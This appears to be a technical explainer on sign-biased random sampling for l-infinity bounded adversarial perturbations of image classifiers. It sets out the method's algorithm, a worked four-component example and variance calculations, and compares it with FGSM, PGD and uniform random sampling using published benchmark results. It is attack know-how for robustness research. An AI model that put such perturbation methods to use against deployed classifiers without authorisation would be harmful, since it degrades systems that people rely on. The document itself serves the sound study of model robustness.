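# Sign-biased random sampling for l-infinity bounded adversarial perturbations, compared with gradient-based and random-search attacks

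## What is an l-infinity bounded perturbation, and why does the gradient's sign matter?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model's answer wrong. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, and much of it requires that no component of the input, such as the red value of one pixel, change by more than a fixed amount ε. This limit is the l-infinity bound. Some search methods follow the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's error changes with each input component. Others try random changes. Sign-biased random sampling, which has no settled name in the literature, combines the two approaches. It draws each component's change at random but favours the direction given by the gradient's sign. Whether this is a good idea depends first on whether the gradient's sign is useful without its size.

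### The l-infinity ball and its corners

A classifier takes an input x, a vector of d numbers, and returns a score for each of K classes. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. For an image, the numbers are pixel values, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The loss measures how badly the model does on an input whose true label is y. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. With ten classes, a loss under 0.69 guarantees a correct prediction and a loss over 2.30 guarantees a wrong one. In between, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes. An attacker who wants a misclassification can therefore try to raise the loss, although a higher loss does not always change the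 prediction.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a random-search attack, gives the standard definition. The point x + δ is an adversarial example if the classifier's prediction there differs from the correct label y, no component of δ exceeds ε in absolute value, and x + δ is still a valid image. The set of all δ that meet the second condition is called the l-infinity ball, although it is a box with sides of length 2ε.

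*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) uses a common budget, ε = 8/255, as its example. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets every value change by up to eight steps, and a 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. A corner of the ball is a perturbation in which every component is exactly +ε or −ε. There are 2 to the power of 3,072 corners, a number with 925 digits. Some of them would push colour values outside the valid range, since a value of 3 cannot fall by eight, so attacks clip the result to that range.

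Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued for limiting the largest change to any component, rather than the total change, from the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react when every component changes by less than that. This argument does not justify the limit of 8/255, which is eight times larger and is a convention. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, give a more practical reason, which is that the l-infinity norm allows the widest range of perturbations for a given ε. Under a Euclidean limit of 8/255, by comparison, one component could change by 8/255 only if all the others did not change. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, concedes that neither norm perfectly models what people notice, but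 each gives an explicit rule to test against.

### Access, success and cost

How an attacker can search the ball depends on their access to the model. With full access, also called white-box access, the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss at any input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also includes knowledge of the training data in this level, and justifies the strong assumption as a test against worst-case adversaries. With access to scores only, the attacker submits inputs, as a customer of a cloud service might, and receives the model's confidence in each class. These scores are enough to compute the loss of any candidate, but they do not reveal its gradient. With access to labels only, the attacker learns whether a candidate succeeded, but not how close a failed one came.

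Plain random sampling works even at this last level, because it needs only a yes or no for each candidate. Biasing the samples towards the gradient's sign requires a gradient, which can come from the model under attack or from a surrogate model, which the attacker owns and whose gradients stand in for the target's.

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack makes the model misclassify. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Suppose a model is right on 95% of clean images and an attack succeeds on 60% of those. Robust accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.40, or 38%. Cinà and colleagues instead define the success rate over all inputs, including those the model misclassifies without an attack. Their rate is therefore always one minus robust accuracy, or 62% in this example. Small differences between published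 figures can come from the choice of definition alone.

Both numbers depend on the attack as well as the model. Zhao defines robust risk as the probability that some perturbation in the ball causes an error. No attack can measure this directly, because failing to find such a perturbation does not prove that none exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. Evaluators tighten the bound by repeating the search and keeping the worst outcome for each image. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, for instance, Durgule (2026) ran projected gradient descent (PGD) on each image from three random starting points. PGD takes repeated small steps based on the gradient's sign and projects back into the ball after each one.

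The computation an attack uses can be measured in forward and backward passes. A forward pass runs the model once on one input and yields its scores. A backward pass yields the slope of the loss for all d components together, and takes computation of the same order as a forward pass. Measuring the slopes for a CIFAR-10 image one at a time, by changing each component slightly and checking the score, would take more than 3,000 forward passes. For attacks without gradients, a query usually means one forward pass. Cinà and colleagues count backward passes as queries too, so their limit of 2,000 queries allows about 1,000 steps of an ordinary gradient attack. Anyone comparing a gradient attack with a random one therefore has to say whether backward passes count as queries.

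### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose that the loss L is linear in the neighbourhood of x, and write g for its gradient there. Then the rise in loss from a perturbation δ is

L(x + δ) − L(x) = g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

The l-infinity bound restricts each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can maximise this sum one term at a time. The i-th term can be no larger than ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Doing this for every component gives

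δ = ε·sign(g), with a rise of ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|).

Zhao derives the same result from Hölder's inequality, using the fact that the l1 norm (the sum of absolute values) is the dual of the l-infinity norm. The best perturbation is a corner of the ball, and the sizes of the gradient components don't affect which corner it is. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this single step as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one forward and one backward pass, plus another forward pass if the attacker wants to check whether it worked.

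The sizes of the gradient's components do matter when a perturbation has a wrong sign. Suppose g = (0.5, −0.1), so the gradient sign is s = (+1, −1) and the largest possible rise in the loss is 0.6ε. If only the second sign is wrong, the loss still rises by 0.4ε, but if only the first is wrong, it falls by 0.4ε. In general, a wrong sign on component i reduces the rise by 2ε|gᵢ|, so a perturbation can disagree with the gradient sign in many places and still raise the loss if the disagreements are mostly on small components.

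Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, object that taking the sign distorts the direction of the step. For a gradient of (0.5, 0.1), the sign vector points 33.7 degrees away from the gradient, which is the direction of steepest ascent for steps of equal Euclidean length. But the l-infinity bound limits the size of each component, not the Euclidean length. Scaling this gradient until its larger component reaches ε gives the perturbation (ε, 0.2ε) and raises the loss by 0.52ε, while the sign step (ε, ε) raises it by 0.6ε. The objection is stronger for small steps well inside the ball, where the bound does not yet restrict them. For perturbations made on one model and used against another, Cheng and colleagues report gains of up to 27.5% over sign-based attacks in untargeted tests, where any wrong class counts as success.

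The formula also shows why changes too small to notice can have a large effect. If the average absolute slope is m, the rise in loss is ε·m·d, which is about 96 times m for a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that many tiny changes add up to a large one when the input has enough dimensions. This assumes that m does not shrink as d grows, which depends on the model rather than on geometry. Random noise lacks this effect because, if each component is as likely to go up as down, the expected value of g·δ is zero and the noise lowers the loss about half the time.

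Their training experiments support this indirectly. A network trained without protection misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples of handwritten digits. Training such a network on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel lowered this only to 86.2%, because the random corners almost never resembled the corner FGSM uses. Training a somewhat larger network on FGSM examples lowered it to 17.9%.

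### Where the linear assumption fails

For two-class logistic regression, FGSM finds the perturbation within the l-infinity bound that raises the loss most. The loss is nonlinear, but it always rises as the linear score w·x + b moves towards the wrong class, so the perturbation that shifts the score furthest also raises the loss most. The prediction flips once ε times the sum of the absolute weights exceeds the distance of the score from zero. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%. They defended this ε, about eight times 8/255, by arguing that the digit images are nearly black and white. With more than two classes, FGSM may not find the worst perturbation even for a linear model, since one perturbation cannot usually line up with the weights of every class.

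Deep networks have no such guarantee, yet the single step often works. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a step along the gradient produces adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder to analyze. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the assumption that the loss is linear near the image. The networks they studied consist of many linear pieces, and their algorithm finds every piece that a given line crosses. If the assumption held, the line from the image to its FGSM counterpart would stay on one piece. It crossed many, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. The gradient along the way differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average.

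That is strong evidence against the linear approximation of the network, but weaker evidence against using the gradient's sign, because FGSM only requires the signs to stay the same. A gradient that grew to three and a half times its size without changing direction would also differ by 250%, but its signs would not change. The experiment did not count how many signs flipped. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance, so the linear approximation may be more accurate for the models that are hardest to attack.

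It can fail badly when a model is trained on single-step attacks. This training takes little compute, but You and Lee describe how the model can suddenly lose its resistance to PGD while still withstanding the attack it trained on, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) traces this to the shape of the loss. When the failure sets in, the second step of an iterative attack is nearly perpendicular to the first, and the gradient at the original image gives almost no information about the rest of the ball. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are uninformative even though adversarial perturbations exist.

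The benchmark by Cinà and colleagues shows how far FGSM's single step falls short of the best attacks in more ordinary cases. Their optimality score reaches 100 when an attack matches, on every image, the smallest successful perturbation found by any of the attacks tested. Across five CIFAR-10 models under the l-infinity norm, FGSM scored 62.9. The best attack, a version of PGD that adapts its step size and targets several wrong classes in turn, scored 97.6 but took 626 seconds to run, compared with 8 seconds for FGSM.

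When the loss is not linear, searching only the corners is still better justified than using FGSM. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, its maximum over the ball is still at a corner, though perhaps not the one FGSM chooses. A loss of arbitrary shape may peak anywhere in the ball. Andriushchenko and colleagues observe that successful l-infinity perturbations usually have the value +ε or −ε in every component, except where the allowed pixel range forces a smaller change.

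## How does sign-biased random sampling work?

An attacker whose FGSM step fails can try other corners of the ball. Sign-biased random sampling picks corners at random, favoring those that share most of their signs with the FGSM corner. The attacker first chooses a maximum number of draws N and a bias parameter β between 0 and 1. The simplest version then has five steps.

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the original input x, and take its sign vector s.
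2. For each component i separately, set δᵢ to +ε·sᵢ with probability (1+β)/2, and to −ε·sᵢ otherwise.
3. Add δ to x and clip the result to the valid input range.
4. Run the model on this candidate, and stop if the model misclassifies it.
5. Otherwise keep the candidate if its loss is the highest so far, and go back to step 2 until there have been N draws.

If every draw fails, the attacker can still use the candidate with the highest loss as a starting point for another attack. Ranking the failed candidates requires the model's scores, whereas step 4 requires only its label. The draws are independent, so a promising candidate doesn't affect the next one. Random search, by contrast, changes the current candidate and keeps the change only if it improves the score.

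The gradient is the only step that takes much compute, and the attacker computes it once. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a paper on attacks that change only a few pixels, counts a backward pass as two forward passes. By that count, 100 steps of PGD take as much compute as 300 forward passes, enough for one gradient and 297 draws at one forward pass each.

Step 2 is equivalent to copying the gradient's sign with probability β for each component, and otherwise choosing a sign at random with equal odds. A random sign matches the gradient's half the time, so the total probability of a match is β + (1−β)/2, which equals (1+β)/2. At β = 0.2, for example, 60% of the signs match on average. Every corner is equally likely at β = 0, and every draw is the same FGSM perturbation at β = 1.

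### A four-component example

For example, if an input has four components and the gradient is g = (3, −1, 2, −0.5), the gradient sign is s = (+1, −1, +1, −1). If the loss is linear, FGSM raises it by (3 + 1 + 2 + 0.5)ε = 6.5ε. With β = 0.6, each sampled sign matches the gradient sign with probability 0.8, and all four match with probability 0.8⁴, about 0.41. Each wrong sign reduces the increase in loss by 2ε|gᵢ|, so errors on components with larger gradients reduce it more.

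| Wrong signs | Probability | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 6.5ε |
| Fourth only | 0.10 | 5.5ε |
| Second only | 0.10 | 4.5ε |
| Third only | 0.10 | 2.5ε |
| First only | 0.10 | 0.5ε |
| Two or more | 0.18 | −6.5ε to 3.5ε |

On average, component i adds (0.8 − 0.2)ε|gᵢ| = 0.6ε|gᵢ| to the loss, so the mean rise is 0.6 × 6.5ε = 3.9ε. Each contribution has variance (1 − 0.6²)ε²gᵢ². The variances sum to 0.64 × 14.25ε² = 9.12ε², which gives a standard deviation of about 3.0ε. The loss falls in about 10% of draws, compared with half of draws at β = 0.

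The loss in this example is linear, so no draw can beat FGSM. Sampling can help only when the loss is nonlinear. Suppose that moving both the first and third components in the gradient's direction causes an interaction that lowers the loss by 5ε, which the gradient at x does not capture. FGSM now raises the loss by only 1.5ε. The best corner matches the gradient's signs in every component except the third and raises the loss by 2.5ε. Each draw finds this corner with a probability of about 0.10, so ten draws have a 66% chance of finding it at least once.

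A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 components, so with β = 0.6 the probability of drawing the FGSM corner is 0.8 to the power of 3,072, or about 10⁻²⁹⁸. A draw has 614 wrong signs on average, with a standard deviation of 22, and two draws typically differ from each other in about 980 components. With a fixed β, the sampler therefore draws corners at nearly the same distance from the FGSM corner each time, and β sets that distance. Unless β is close to 1, the sampler will practically never try a corner that differs from FGSM's in only a few dozen signs.

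Without any bias, an attacker needs a great many draws to find a corner that even weakly resembles the gradient. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the number of uniformly random corners an attacker must draw before one reaches a given cosine similarity with the gradient. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For a 50% chance of reaching a similarity of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image, the bound is about 15 trillion draws if its unspecified constant is 1. That is far too pessimistic. Unless a few components dominate the gradient, the similarity of a random corner roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√3,072, or 0.018, so about 50 million draws are enough. With β = 0.125, which makes only 56% of the signs agree with the gradient's, a single draw already has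 an average similarity of about 0.1 if the gradient's components also follow a bell curve.

### Earlier uses of the same draw

The idea has no settled name, but *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) used almost exactly this draw for another purpose, to test how accurately an attacker without gradient access must estimate the gradient for FGSM to work. The researchers computed the true gradient sign, kept a randomly chosen k percent of its components and set the rest to +1 or −1 at random. This "random-k" draw corresponds to β = k/100. The only difference is that random-k fixes the number of copied signs, while step 2 lets it vary. For the 268,203 input components of Inception v3, a classifier for ImageNet photographs, that number would vary by only about 0.4% at k = 20.

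Ilyas and colleagues drew one perturbation per image for 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05, or about 13/255. At k = 20, the classifier got more than 60% of the images wrong. This is impressive for a perturbation in which two signs out of five disagree with the gradient, but it probably overstates the method's effect. They describe the figure as a share of all 1,000 images, which would include those that the classifier gets wrong without an attack.

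Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, repeated the experiment and called it "noisy FGSM". They counted only images the model had classified correctly, which left 792 of 1,000 for ImageNet. They also tested CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On all three datasets, copying the signs of the largest 30% of gradient components was enough to make the models misclassify about 70% of the images. The networks had not been trained to resist attacks, and the perturbation limits were generous (12/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST).

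Both teams drew once per image because they were studying gradient estimates, not proposing an attack. No published work appears to have tested repeating the draw up to N times. The most similar method from another family is the sampler in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026), which shifts Gaussian noise towards an attack's direction by an adjustable amount.

### More bias where the gradient is large

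The simplest sampler treats large and small gradient components alike, although a wrong sign on a large one matters more. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's "top-k" version corrects this with a hard cutoff, copying the signs of the largest components and choosing the others at random. In the four-component example, copying the top half always gets the first and third signs right. The mean rise is 5ε, with a standard deviation of 1.1ε, and the rise is never less than 3.5ε. Copying half the signs on average without regard to size (β = 0.5) gives a mean of only 3.25ε and a standard deviation of 3.3ε.

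A smoother rule gives each component its own bias, βᵢ = tanh(|gᵢ|/τ), where τ is a constant that the attacker sets. As |gᵢ| grows, the bias rises from 0 and levels off at 1. A corner's probability then grows exponentially with the rise in loss that the linear approximation predicts for it. For τ = 2, the four biases are 0.91, 0.46, 0.76 and 0.24. Their average is close to 0.6, but the mean rise is 4.8ε instead of 3.9ε, and the standard deviation is 2.1ε instead of 3.0ε.

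These gains assume that the sizes of the gradient's components are reliable, which they are not in the example with the hidden side effect. There, top-k always pushes the first and third components together, so it never finds the best corner, and the smooth rule finds it about half as often as a uniform bias does. Concentrating the bias on large components improves the sampler when the linear approximation holds, but an attacker needs the sampler least in that case.

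*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures how reliable the sizes and signs of gradient components are for an attacker that may change only a few pixels but can give them any value. For each possible pixel change, it compares the effect predicted by the gradient with the true effect on the margin, which is the true class's score minus the best score of any other class. On nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public benchmark of models built to resist attacks, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28. The signs were more reliable. The attacker can push each of a colour pixel's three values to its upper or lower limit, which gives eight options, and the gradient's signs picked the best one in 26–36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance. On two models trained specifically against few-pixel attacks, the correlation for sizes was negative and the signs did worse than random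 choices. Full pixel changes are much larger than 8/255, so the gradient's linear approximation should be more accurate under an l-infinity limit of that size. Even so, the results support a mild preference for large components rather than a strict one.

The choice between a single β and a bias based on size matters less if the components are similar in size, and the two options are the same if all the components are equal in size. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that the components were similar in size on the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models they attacked.

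### Corners or the inside of the ball

The sampler could also draw the size of each change, for instance uniformly between 0 and ε, and use β only for its direction. If the loss is linear, this halves the mean rise, from 3.9ε to 1.95ε in the example, and lowers the standard deviation to about 1.9ε. Sampling inside the ball is worthwhile only if the model's loss peaks there. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a deterministic method of this kind, a variant of FGSM that uses the gradient itself in place of its sign.

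Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, built two searches that don't need gradients, one over the corners of the l-infinity ball and one over values inside it. The corner version learns from queries how likely each component should be to take the value +ε. They expected corners to work better with a moderate number of queries, and values inside the ball to work better when a small perturbation has to be precise. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly left open whether corners suffice, but results from their attack suggest that corners often do. The attack flips blocks of signs and keeps the flips that raise the loss. It fooled an unprotected MNIST model on all 1,000 test images after trying about 12 of the 2^784 corners per image. In a longer run against a protected model, the loss dipped each time the attack restarted from its latest result.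 Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly suspected that the candidates were no longer at corners by then.

Clipping moves some components inside the ball and can make noise harmful. Suppose a pixel value is already 0 and the gradient sign is −1. Following the gradient sign changes nothing because the value cannot fall, but going against it raises the value by the full ε and lowers the loss. Sampling such a component can therefore lower the loss but never raise it. Digit images, which are mostly black, may have hundreds of these components. A simple remedy is to leave them unchanged.

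### Changing β or the gradient between draws

With a fixed β, all N draws come from the same thin shell of corners. The attacker can instead start at β = 1 and lower it after each failure, so that the first draw is FGSM and later draws are farther from the FGSM corner. For a CIFAR-10 image, β = 0.9 means about 154 wrong signs, and β = 0.6 means about 614. Lowering β this way leaves fewer draws for each shell, so a fixed β is better if most successful corners lie at one distance and the attacker knows roughly what that distance is.

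*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) describes a related setting, bias strength, in an attack that has access only to the model's labels and takes its gradient from a surrogate model. At a bias strength of 1, one of the attack's steps is equivalent to an iteration of PGD. The experiments used a strength of 0.3 throughout.

The attacker may also compute new gradients during the search, but at points other than x, since recomputing the gradient at x would give the same result. One published attack, which *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) uses as a test, first moves every component by ε/2 in a random direction. It then computes the gradient at the noisy point and takes a gradient-sign step. The noise can therefore change the signs of the gradient itself, whereas the basic sampler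 only flips signs after computing the gradient. Adding noise first helps if the gradient at x is uninformative, as it can be under gradient masking. But if every draw needs its own gradient, each draw takes as much computation as four forward passes instead of one: three for the gradient, again counting a backward pass as two, and one to test the candidate. The same amount of computation then allows only about a quarter as many draws.

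How quickly a gradient goes out of date depends on the model. Ilyas and colleagues followed an iterative attack on ImageNet images and found a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (an angle of about 26 degrees) between the gradients at successive steps. At that rate, an attacker could reuse a gradient for at least a few small steps. The basic sampler uses the gradient over a greater distance, because each draw goes straight from x to a corner. This is riskier, since Sotoudeh and Thakur measured large changes in the gradient on the way to the FGSM corner. One compromise is to recompute the gradient only after a candidate has raised the loss and become the new starting point, as *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does in its few-pixel attack. The draws then depend on one another, and the method is a random search with a gradient bias.

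## How much does a given bias gain over uniform random sampling?

For inputs with thousands of components, even a small bias raises the loss more than a very large number of unbiased draws would. If the loss is linear, this follows from the mean and variance of the increase in loss from one draw.

### The rise in loss from a single draw

Let bᵢ be +1 if the sampled sign of component i matches the gradient sign and −1 if it does not. The component then adds ε|gᵢ|bᵢ to the loss. Since bᵢ is +1 with probability (1+β)/2, its mean is β. Its square is always 1, so its variance is 1 − β². The sampler chooses each sign independently, so the means and the variances both add up across components:

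mean rise = βε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = βε‖g‖₁

variance of the rise = ε²(1 − β²)(g₁² + … + g_d²) = ε²(1 − β²)‖g‖₂²

Here ‖g‖₁ is the l1 norm and ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean norm. FGSM raises a linear loss by ε‖g‖₁, so a biased draw achieves a fraction β of that on average, the same rise as FGSM with a limit of βε. For example, at β = 0.2 and a limit of 8/255, a draw is on average as strong as FGSM at 1.6/255.

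The mean rise grows faster than the standard deviation as inputs get larger. Each extra component adds to the mean, but the random errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation grows only with the square root of d, the number of components. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 components, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. If the components' sizes have the same distribution in both, the mean rise is 49 times as large for the ImageNet input, and the standard deviation is 7 times as large.

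The comparison with uniform sampling depends on the ratio ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂. The average rise from a uniform draw is zero, and FGSM's rise is this many standard deviations above it. The ratio equals √d if all components have the same size, and 1 if only one of them is nonzero. If the components follow a Gaussian distribution, their average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times their standard deviation, and the ratio is about √(2d/π), which is 44 for CIFAR-10 and 310 for ImageNet.

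### One biased draw against a million uniform ones

The rise from a uniform draw is a sum of many small independent terms, so it also roughly follows a bell curve. The best of a million such draws is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above zero. A single biased draw matches that on average when β times the norm ratio is 4.9. The table also covers other numbers of draws.

| Uniform draws | Typical best, in standard deviations | Matching β, CIFAR-10 | Matching β, ImageNet |
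|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.057 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 0.11 | 0.016 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 | 0.14 | 0.020 |

One biased draw needs only 55.5% of its signs correct on CIFAR-10, and 50.8% on ImageNet, to match a million uniform draws. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the loss is linear across the whole ball, that the gradient's components follow a bell curve, and that clipping has no effect.

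The best of N uniform draws improves roughly with the square root of the logarithm of N, so matching β = 0.2 on a CIFAR-10 image would take more than 10¹⁸ draws. Biased draws gain just as little from repetition. Finding the best of 1,000 draws at β = 0.2 takes 1,000 forward passes, and the result is about as good as an average draw at β = 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and only β = 0.21 on ImageNet.

Uniform random sampling is also a weak baseline. The best of a million uniform draws achieves about 11% of FGSM's rise on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% on ImageNet.

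In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) studied the same gap by comparing the level of random noise that changes a prediction in a given share of draws with the smallest perturbation that changes it at all. For a linear classifier with weight vector w and noise drawn uniformly from the l-infinity ball, they proved that the two differ by a factor of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times a constant that depends on the chosen share. The result extends to networks whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the image, with the gradient at the boundary in place of w. They also proved that the necessary noise decreases only slowly as the required share of successful draws falls, for example to one in a million.

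They tested this on VGG-19, an image classifier, with 200 ImageNet photographs and a success share of 1.5%. A simple formula with one constant, fitted on a linear digit classifier, predicted the results well. For 150,528 components, it puts the necessary noise at about 160 times the smallest successful perturbation, compared with about 250 in the Gaussian calculation above. The figure may be lower because the true gradients are more uneven than a bell curve, and because noise can succeed by pushing an image into any of 999 wrong classes instead of just one. The gap is still large. Franceschi and colleagues found that most of the images could be reduced to 3 bits, a severe loss of detail, without changing VGG-19's answer.

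Uniform noise sometimes fools a network if the limit is large enough. *Robust and Information-theoretically Safe Bias Classifier against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) added a random number between −0.2 and 0.2 to every pixel value of CIFAR-10 images. The limit of 0.2 is 51/255, more than six times the usual budget. About 11.8% of the draws fooled an ordinary VGG-19, and 2.5% fooled one trained on adversarial examples. These draws came from inside the ball rather than at its corners, which reduces the standard deviation of the rise in loss by a factor of √3, so under a linear loss they were about as strong as random corners at 29/255.

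### When a few components dominate the gradient

A small bias has an advantage over uniform sampling only when many components affect the loss. If only one does, a uniform draw gets its sign right half the time, and the best of ten draws almost certainly matches FGSM. If 31 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 components have equal slopes and the rest have zero slope, the best of a million uniform draws typically gets 28 of the 31 signs right and raises the loss 81% as much as FGSM does. A single biased draw would need β = 0.81 to match that, instead of 0.11.

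Real gradients seem much closer to the Gaussian case. Ilyas and colleagues examined the gradients of an ordinary Inception v3 for 5,000 ImageNet images and found no small set of components that held most of the squared length. They also found no such set after rewriting the gradients in terms of wavelets or principal components, two standard ways of making image data more compact.

Adversarial training makes gradients more uneven. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, measured this with Hoyer sparsity, which is 0 if all components have the same size and 1 if only one is nonzero. Its formula is

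(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1),

so it converts directly into the norm ratio. For two-layer networks that tell CIFAR-10's frogs from its ships, the sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training and 0.20 after adversarial training. The corresponding norm ratios are 49 and 45, and the β that matches a million uniform draws is 0.10 or 0.11. The Gaussian assumption is therefore slightly pessimistic for the ordinary network and almost exact for the adversarially trained one.

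Lunk and colleagues found the same trend in deeper networks, which are closer to the models people usually attack. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, training against larger l-infinity perturbations made the gradients sparser, while training against perturbations with a Euclidean limit did not. They attribute this to l-infinity training in effect penalising ‖g‖₁, which determines FGSM's rise, because penalties on an l1 norm tend to push many components towards zero. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks in the limit of infinite data and width. A sparsity of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image would lower the norm ratio to 28 and raise the matching β to 0.17, which still requires only 59% of the signs to be correct.

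### What sampling can gain over FGSM

A small bias easily beats uniform sampling, but under a linear loss no β below 1 beats FGSM. Sampling's extra forward passes are worthwhile only if the loss is curved, the gradient is unreliable, or someone needs many different perturbations.

Curvature helps less than one might expect. Suppose the loss is quadratic, and let H be the matrix of its second derivatives, which describe how each slope changes as each component moves. The mean rise is then

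βε‖g‖₁ + ½ε²[β²·sᵀHs + (1 − β²)·tr H].

The term sᵀHs is the curvature along FGSM's direction, and tr H is the sum of the curvatures along the individual components. Suppose tr H is zero, the linear part of FGSM's rise is 10, and curvature takes away 8. FGSM then raises the loss by only 2. At β = 0.6, the linear part is 6 and curvature takes away 0.36 × 8 = 2.9, so the mean rise is 3.1. The draws beat FGSM on average because FGSM overshoots, but a single FGSM step of size 0.6ε would also raise the loss by 3.1. Sampling has an advantage over this shorter step only if tr H is positive, or if the draws differ enough that the best one raises the loss well above the mean.

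Sampling helps more when the gradient is unreliable. Suppose the attacker's gradient comes from another model and has the correct sign for only 52% of a CIFAR-10 image's components, with errors unrelated to the components' sizes. For a linear loss and Gaussian components, as before, following this gradient exactly raises the loss by 1.8 standard deviations. The best of 1,000 uniform draws raises it by 3.2, and the best of 1,000 draws with β near 0.5 raises it by 3.7. If 60% of the signs are correct, following them exactly raises the loss by 8.8, and 1,000 draws with the best possible β (about 0.94) increase this only to 9.4. An attacker therefore does better to sample widely when the gradient is almost useless and to follow it closely otherwise.

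The remaining reason to sample is to get varied perturbations. Two independent draws differ in a fraction (1 − β²)/2 of their components. At β = 0.8, that is 18%, or about 550 components of a CIFAR-10 image, and each draw raises the loss by 80% as much as FGSM on average if the loss is linear. A researcher can therefore generate a set of distinct perturbations, for example to train a model on, that are only modestly weaker than FGSM's.

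### How the calculation compares with the noisy FGSM experiment

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's "noisy FGSM" experiment partly tests the calculation. Perturbations that copied the signs of the largest 30% of gradient components had about 65% of all signs correct and fooled the models on about 70% of images.

In a Gaussian gradient, the largest 30% of components by magnitude account for 58% of ‖g‖₁. A perturbation that copies their signs should therefore be as strong on average as FGSM with 58% of the limit, which for ImageNet means 7.4/255 instead of 13/255. Copying the signs of a random 30% would only match FGSM with 30% of the limit.

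The clearest figure for randomly chosen components comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who reported a misclassification rate of more than 60% on ImageNet with 20% of the signs copied. That rate probably includes images that Inception v3 gets wrong without an attack, which made up 208 of the 1,000 in Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's sample. If the share was similar here, the perturbation fooled the model on about half of the images it had classified correctly. In the linear calculation, this perturbation is as strong as FGSM at 2.6/255. The weaker perturbation fooled fewer images, as the calculation predicts, but two results from different samples can't confirm much more than that order.

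It also makes the result less surprising. Ordinary networks often fail under very small perturbations if nearly all the signs are right. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to change how GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, labeled a photograph of a panda. Their step size was 1/255, the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store. A limit of 13/255 is 13 times as large, so an attack can succeed even if most of the perturbation is wasted.

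The linear calculation does not match the CIFAR-10 results. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also ran FGSM under a Euclidean limit, which allowed it to change each component by only about 2.3/255. With every sign correct, it fooled the model on 68% of images. The noisy version, which copied the signs of the largest 30% of components, had a limit of 12/255. That should make it as strong as FGSM at 7/255 if the gradient is Gaussian, or at 3.6/255 if all components are the same size. Both are clearly larger than 2.3/255, yet the noisy version fooled about the same share of images. Either random signs do more harm than the linear calculation predicts, or FGSM's success levels off well before 12/255 because the loss is curved. In both cases, the claim that 30% of the signs are "enough" depends on the large 12/255 limit. When the noisy version was run under the smaller Euclidean limits, misclassification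 dropped significantly on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

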